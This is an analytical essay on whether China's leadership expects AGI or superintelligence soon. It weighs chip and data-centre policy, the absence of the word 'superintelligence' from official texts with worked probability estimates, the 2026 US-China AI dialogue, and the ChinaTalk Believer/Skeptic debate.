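Large sums can make China's leaders seem more committed to AGI than they are. ChinaTalk's believer cites the $47 billion chip fund as a sign that China is "going all in", but the sceptic rightly answers that economic or military needs would justify the same money. China's missiles, cars and phones need chips, and the first Big Fund dates from 2014, when hardly anyone in any government was planning for AGI.

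The subsidies for AI chips are even more clearly aimed at self-reliance. In the DigiChina forum, Charles Sun reports that some data centres using Chinese AI processors have had their electricity costs cut by up to half, and that the finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20% cheaper when officials compare bids. Both measures favour Chinese products regardless of how the chips are used. In May 2026 a spokeswoman for the planning agency said it would guide Chinese models to run on Chinese chips, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet. She wanted AI to keep developing quickly and to stay under China's own control. A government worried about further American restrictions would adopt these policies even if it thought AGI would never be built.

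China has even more mundane reasons to build data centres. The 4 trillion yuan for computing is part of a "Six Networks" initiative that the planning agency presents as a way to expand domestic demand and steady the economy. The other five networks carry water, electricity, communications, goods, and gas and sewage. The agency expects about 5 trillion yuan for underground pipes, more than for computing. China also has wind and solar farms that produce more power than the grid can use. Damien Ma's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) discusses whether data centres could absorb some of the surplus.

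Military motives are harder to assess because the armed forces publish little about what they buy. The megaproject's successor has defence among its aims, and a secret cluster is possible. But during the 2026 chip shortage, it would have been hard to hide the diversion of several hundred thousand processors from companies waiting to buy them. Reuters' sources blame the shortage on American rules and limited factory capacity, and do not mention the state taking chips for itself. This is some evidence against a very large secret project, but almost none against a small one.

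### Who gets the chips when there aren't enough

How Beijing divides Chinese-made AI chips during the shortage would be the best evidence of whether it expects AGI or wants AI mainly for growth. Spreading AI through the economy takes many chips in many places, because every chatbot question and factory robot decision uses computing power, while training the most capable model possible takes many chips in one place. If leaders expected AGI to settle the contest with America, they would give the best of Huawei's output to one or two laboratories, even if companies went without and the AI+ initiative missed its 2027 targets. If they wanted AI mainly for growth, they would let customers buy what they could afford and build data centres where demand was highest.

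So far the record fits the second leadership. According to Reuters, Tencent is considering buying more from Enflame, a chipmaker it backs, Alibaba plans to spend more on its own chip unit, and ByteDance will use its own designs alongside chips from Huawei and Cambricon. The companies are choosing their own suppliers, and no official is setting priorities among them. The industry ministry wants data centres that answer users' requests to be built according to need, alongside the big clusters. But the American restrictions were only weeks old, and Beijing may not have had time to respond.

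The state's treatment of two start-ups will be an early test of what Xi expects. Z.ai has fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model, and Moonshot has warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. If Xi thought either might soon build a decisive technology, he could give it computing time on Sugon 8000 or the state telecoms companies' clusters. That alone would prove little, since governments often help promising companies. But ordinary industrial policy would no longer be a good explanation if the state took the time away from paying customers and other laboratories, kept it for training general models and stopped the start-up from publishing the models.

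## What the absence of the word superintelligence can and cannot show

By late 2026, China's top leaders had not used the word "superintelligence" in any major public text and had used "general AI" only occasionally. The table covers ten top-level texts and shows only whether each contains the Chinese phrase.

| Date | Text | General AI (通用人工智能) | Superintelligence (超级智能) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | Yes | No |
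| October 2018 | Readout of the Politburo study session on AI | No | No |
| April 2023 | Readout of the Politburo meeting on the economy | Yes | No |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision on reform | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| April 2025 | Readout of the Politburo study session on AI | No | No |
| August 2025 | State Council opinions on the AI+ initiative | Apparently not | Apparently not |
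| October 2025 | Party proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan | No | No |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Yes | Apparently not |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference | No | No |
| September 2026 | Readout of Xi's talks with Trump | No | No |

The 2017 plan does contain the four characters 超级智能, but only because they fall next to each other in a phrase about computing facilities.

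People in China use the word "superintelligence" openly. A centre at Fudan University published a report on the age of superintelligence in July 2026, the same month Xi spoke in Shanghai. Eddie Wu of Alibaba predicts superintelligence in his speeches, and a *People's Daily* commentator has interviewed a scientist about its dangers. CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University, notes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have both discussed AGI in public. The top leaders, by contrast, have not used the word "superintelligence", and they could have several reasons for this.

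### Why leaders might not use the word

The simplest explanation for the word's absence is that China's leaders don't expect superintelligence, or don't expect it soon enough to plan for. If so, their other decisions should also rest on ordinary assumptions about the future, and the published ones do. The 15th Five-Year Plan has modest targets for jobs and growth, and when Xi explained the proposals for it to the Central Committee, he talked about household consumption. This explanation also implies that the leadership's private papers don't mention superintelligence either, but outsiders can't check that.

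Official style might also keep the word out. Party drafters write instructions for officials, who have little use for forecasts of what machines may one day do. Drafters have often left out other new topics too, as we would expect if style were the reason. The April 2025 readout did not mention large language models or agents, and the readout of a speech by Xi in January 2026 left out his remarks on AI. But the Five-Year Plan covers nuclear fusion, a station on the Moon and the defence of the Earth from asteroids, so planners evidently can name remote possibilities when they want somebody to work on them. Style is therefore a better explanation for why Xi doesn't predict superintelligence than for why no plan asks scientists to study it or regulators to prepare for it.

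Diplomacy may also explain the word's absence. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, the week that Trump returned to office and DeepSeek released R1. ChinaTalk quotes his remark about avoiding "unrestrained international competition", which a vice premier would say to foreign executives whether or not China was racing. He could have been describing China's position accurately, or trying to persuade Americans to slow down while China raced. He also ruled out only "unrestrained" competition, which is compatible with a great deal of ordinary competition.

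If diplomacy explained why leaders don't say "superintelligence", they should be more careful in front of foreigners than at home. Xi did the opposite in July 2026, when he told foreign guests in Shanghai about thinking machines and loss of control. Diplomats should also have objected to "general AI" in the Five-Year Plan, which foreign governments study closely. They might have accepted the phrase because it can be translated harmlessly as "general-purpose AI", whereas 超级智能 has no harmless translation. Diplomacy only gives leaders a reason not to talk about winning a race to superintelligence. Xi could still call superintelligence a danger to all countries, and many foreign scientists would applaud him.

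Secrecy could also explain the leaders' silence, but a government with a secret programme would want its scientists to be silent as well. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. The silence was informative because physicists had been publishing freely until then. China's leaders have never talked publicly about superintelligence, while its scientists and founders talk about it more and more, and its leading companies publish their models. Only the reported limits on foreign travel by AI researchers fit the secrecy explanation, and those could have other motives. Leaders might also discuss superintelligence privately without having any programme. Outsiders would see no trace of such discussions, so they couldn't refute this possibility,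 but the public silence doesn't support it either.

Finally, the leaders may think in different concepts. A Marxist who expected AI to overturn the economy might write about productive forces and relations of production without using the word "superintelligence". If so, the same ideas should appear under other names, and some do. The State Council wrote of a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces, and Xi asked how people should get along with machines when they begin to think. But none of the ten texts describes machines that improve themselves without human help, or a lead in AI that rivals could never close. Only the 2017 plan mentions thinking near or above the human level, and there it means people and machines working together.

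More than one of these explanations may be true. China's leadership would have drafters, diplomats and secrets whether or not it expected superintelligence, so the word would likely be absent either way. Its absence is therefore weak evidence of what the leadership expects.

### How far silence should move an estimate

Public silence about superintelligence is only weak evidence that China's leaders don't expect AGI soon, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer starts with a 20% chance that they do expect it. Suppose also that leaders who expect it would have a 70% chance of staying silent, since some would have used the word by now, perhaps to mobilise officials. Leaders who don't expect it would have a 95% chance of staying silent, since a few would mention superintelligence anyway, perhaps to please foreign scientists. Silence would then lower the observer's estimate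 from 20% to about 16%.

Imagine 1,000 leaderships that match the observer's starting estimate:

- 200 expect AGI soon, and 140 of them are silent.
- 800 don't expect it soon, and 760 of them are silent.

Of the 900 silent leaderships, 140 expect AGI soon, which is about 16%. Silence has lowered the estimate by only four percentage points.

Repeating this calculation for every text in the table would be a mistake, because the texts are not independent. Drafters copy approved wording from one document into the next, and a decision to avoid a word in 2018 would probably still apply in 2025. Ten separate reductions would bring the estimate down to about 1%, wrongly suggesting near certainty. Ten texts without the word are somewhat stronger evidence than one, because the leaders had more chances to use it and circumstances changed, but they are much less than ten times as strong.

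Leaders' actions can change the estimate further. China has no known crash programme to build AGI, meaning one that pools the best chips in one or two laboratories under central command. Suppose the chance of having no such programme is 40% for leaders who expect AGI soon and 95% for leaders who don't. The first figure is fairly high because such leaders might still leave the work to companies. Then 56 of the 140 silent leaderships that expect AGI soon would have no programme, as would 722 of the 760 that don't expect it. The estimated chance that China's leaders expect AGI soon would fall from 16% to 56 out of 778, or about 7%.

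This assumes that silence and the lack of a visible programme are independent once we know what the leaders expect, but they may not be. A secretive leadership would both avoid the word and hide its programme. At the extreme, every leadership that expects AGI soon and has no visible programme would also be silent. There would then be 80 of them instead of 56, and the estimate would be about 10%, so the assumption has a moderate effect.

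A shortage of chips matters more, because if leaders wanted a crash programme but couldn't get the hardware, the absence of a programme is weaker evidence that they don't expect AGI soon. Only one number from the example changes in the table, the chance that leaders who expect AGI soon would have no crash programme.

| Chance of no crash programme, if leaders expect AGI soon | Estimate after silence and no programme |
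|---|---|
| 40% (as above) | 7% |
| 55% | 10% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 85% | 14% |

At 95% the shortage would explain everything, the missing programme would be no evidence at all, and the estimate would stay at 16%.

ChinaTalk's Believer argues that China would have built larger clusters if it had had the chips, which in effect implies a number near the bottom of the table. A number nearer the top is more reasonable, because a shortage can explain a small programme more easily than the lack of one, and it doesn't explain why officials have mostly spread out the chips they have.

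The answer also depends on the starting point. An observer who began at 50% would reach about 24% with the original numbers, and would still think it quite possible that the leaders expect AGI soon. Two observers can therefore agree about all the evidence and still disagree about what Xi expects. Under these assumptions, though, the missing programme is considerably stronger evidence than the missing word.

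### September 2026: Washington changes its vocabulary

In September 2026 the American government adopted the word "superintelligence" and urged others to do the same, which gave Beijing an unusually easy opportunity to use it.

On 22 September Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the US government would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its official documents and that he hoped other countries would follow, according to etnet. Lianhe Zaobao reports that he wanted the change because the old name undersold the technology and the new one sounded much better and was more accurate. He was renaming existing technology, not forecasting a more powerful one.

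Xi began a state visit to the United States the next day. In Xinhua's Chinese readout of their talks on 24 September, Xi calls both countries AI powers and says they should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He calls for human control of the technology and joint efforts to prevent its abuse. The readout uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI (人工智能) throughout, including when it reports Trump as saying that AI concerns the future of humanity. Trump had announced two days earlier that his government would drop the term "AI".

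The two governments then published different accounts of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both in English.

| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| What they are about | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
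| New channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also claimed both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese list of outcomes mentions no such agreement. On 26 September, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about the American wording. In Xinhua's English version, *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American choice of term. In the Chinese text, published by the state broadcaster CCTV, the word for superintelligence occurs only in the reporter's question.

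The spokesperson used the verb 尊重 ("respect") rather than 欢迎 ("welcome"), which Chinese diplomats use to show approval of a proposal. The spokesperson also called the American term a 提法, or set phrase, politely making clear that it was the Americans' phrase. The spokesperson added that AI was still developing and that countries could look for a consensus as things changed, which leaves Beijing free to adopt the term later.

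The refusal is weak evidence about whether Xi expects superintelligence. A leader who didn't expect it would have no reason to call ordinary software by that name, and a leader who did might keep the word for something much more powerful. Either might also dislike taking his vocabulary from Trump. The episode does show something about style, because Beijing kept its own term even when using the American one would have been a friendly and easy gesture that alarmed nobody in Washington. So diplomatic caution about alarming Americans can't be the only reason the word is missing from Chinese texts, since the Americans were asking Beijing to use it.

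It also shows that the presence of the word can mean little. If Xi had agreed to use the word, 超级智能 might have filled the Chinese documents by October, and a reader counting words would have concluded that China's leaders had changed their expectations, when they had only adopted the word as a courtesy to a foreign president who preferred how it sounded.

### What the talks produced by December

China and the United States had agreed to hold talks on AI before anyone renamed the subject. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Xi and Trump agreed to the talks during Trump's visit to China in May. The first round took place in September during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Commerce Ministry's spokesman announced it briefly, after a longer account of tariffs,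 a trade council and an investment council. According to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two delegations.

Those are the people who negotiate on trade, so one might conclude that Beijing sees AI as another economic issue. Earlier talks with the Biden administration point in a similar direction. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that the Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, while the agencies that usually negotiate on technical matters only played a supporting role. China seemed to treat those talks largely as a way to steady relations with Washington, much as it had treated climate talks. The American side was more concerned with national security.

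This is weak evidence that Chinese leaders were not preoccupied with superintelligence. The United States also sent its treasury secretary in 2026, even though his government was using the word "superintelligence" in its documents. Trade officials were leading the most active channel between the two countries, which is reason enough to add AI to it.

The Foreign Ministry revealed little more that autumn. On 28 September a foreign journalist suggested that the new dialogue followed the American approach, which focuses on safety and warnings between particular countries, and asked whether China was changing its own approach. According to the Russian agency Sputnik, the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and said that China was also willing to talk to the Americans. On 8 October a reporter asked about the date of the next meeting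 and the rank of those attending. Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department in charge, the financial news site Wallstreetcn reports.

Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. He said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If China took it up, testing before release would be the most revealing item on the agenda. A government worried about what the most capable models might do by themselves would need to examine them before anyone used them, while one worried only about fraud and deepfakes could regulate finished products. But this was the American account of what the talks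 would cover, and in the same speech Bessent promised competition for AI supremacy.

Xi and Trump met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the APEC summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. According to United Daily News, citing Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it always remained under human control. Trump told Fox News that they would work together on reasonable rules. *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026) reports that Trump also told NBC that he and Xi had talked about "super intelligence" and agreed that at least minimal limits would be good. When NBC asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions.

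In the only known account of Xi discussing something that an American president called superintelligence, neither man appears to have settled what the word meant. Xi could have left thinking they had discussed chatbots, autonomous weapons or machines more capable than humanity.

The following day Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. It adds that Xi and Biden agreed in November 2024 that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent is right, the new understanding covers many more decisions than that agreement.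 But according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance.

An agreement of this kind is weak evidence of whether leaders expect AGI, because commanders have good reason to keep a person in charge of any software that can misidentify targets.

Only the American government used the word "superintelligence", but by the beginning of December the two governments had made almost exactly the same commitments. Their talks had produced a promise to set up a channel for reporting incidents, with no public definition of an incident, and general statements about human control. United Daily News reported that they had scheduled another round for 27 November, but neither government seems to have published any results by the beginning of December. Trump and Xi expected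 to meet for a fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami later that month.

### The Believer and the Skeptic

In early 2025 a contributor to ChinaTalk wrote the best-known attempt to weigh the evidence as a whole, a debate between two invented characters. Its format comes from an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on whether AI will keep improving as models get larger. The Believer argues that China is racing the United States to AGI, and the Skeptic doubts it. They discuss policymakers, then laboratories and investors, then chips.

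The Skeptic points out that Chinese companies had to wait months for a licence before releasing a chatbot to the public, and concludes that a government in a race would not delay its own companies. The Believer replies that a government can be careful and still believe in AGI. Chinese thinkers have warned that AGI might threaten human survival, and they would not worry about that unless they believed in extremely powerful AI.

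The Believer has the slightly stronger argument in this exchange. The licences apply to products for the public, so a company can keep training more capable models while it waits for one. A government that wanted AGI and feared what people might read online would behave this way. But the Believer's argument about danger applies to the thinkers who gave the warnings, and not necessarily to Xi, who can ask for safeguards without expecting the disaster.

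The contributor sides with the Skeptic, especially on government policy, because there is no clear evidence that senior policymakers expect AGI soon. According to the contributor, these policymakers treat AI as one important technology among many, and when they discuss it they tend to mean things like industrial automation. The contributor also found no central push for AGI and an enormous funding gap between Chinese and American laboratories. The contributor thought the Believer's best point was that DeepSeek had changed the conversation and might lead to something larger.

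This verdict depends heavily on absences, some of which are stronger evidence than others. Outsiders have seen no clear evidence that China's leaders expect AGI soon, but that is different from clear evidence that they don't. The Skeptic confuses the two, declaring at one point that nobody in Zhongnanhai is "feeling the AGI". Nothing in the debate supports a claim that strong. The lack of a central push is better evidence, because a push would be hard to hide and leaders in a hurry would have good reason to start one.

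The contributor is more careful than the Skeptic and qualifies the verdict in three ways. The debate is about what China wants and does not consider whether it could succeed. Asking "Is China racing to AGI?" treats the country as a single actor, when founders, officials and investors want different things. The arguments also come from a particular moment and could soon be out of date.

The verdict on government policy still stands, although some of the numbers behind it are out of date. For example, the Skeptic's point that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 processors no longer holds. The contributor's two signs of a real change, centralised resources and a new tone in public statements, were still mostly missing in late 2026. Resources remained scattered, and the tone had changed somewhat on safety but hardly at all on AGI.

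One commenter on the debate had taken part in "Track II" dialogues on AI, which are unofficial meetings between experts from different countries, and had met more sceptics than believers there. The commenter rightly called this "hardly dispositive", since the participants are not the leadership and may not say everything they think. It at least suggests that public silence doesn't hide a widespread private conviction among Chinese experts.

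### Reading too much into "general AI"

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat each appearance of "general AI" as a sign that China's leaders believe in AGI. The LessWrong post announcing that China had made AGI part of its Five-Year Plan came close to this, as did Johnson, who reads the single line in the 2017 plan as a national objective.

Whether the phrase appears in a text is a poor guide to what the leaders believe. As the table at the start of this section shows, it appeared in April 2023, had disappeared by the summer of 2024, returned in March 2026 and was gone again by July. It is implausible that the leaders' belief in AGI changed each time. The phrase came and went because different people drafted the texts for different purposes, and because officials acquired more exact words for the products they had in mind.

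The same arithmetic applies as for silence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that planners would have a 60% chance of including a clause on exploring general AI if the leaders expected AGI soon, and a 50% chance if they didn't. The second figure is high because planners also fund fusion and Moon bases, and because scientists had been asking for such a clause for years. An observer who initially saw a 20% chance that the leaders expected AGI soon should then raise it to about 23%. The clause is evidence of what the state is willing to support, but it should barely change estimates of what Xi expects by 2030.

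The text around the term 通用人工智能 (AGI) is more informative than the term itself. Planners who expected AGI soon would need to give a date, say what a system must be able to do to qualify, or tell ministries how to prepare for machines that could do most jobs. Any of these would be strong evidence of that expectation, even in a document that only called the technology "new-generation AI".
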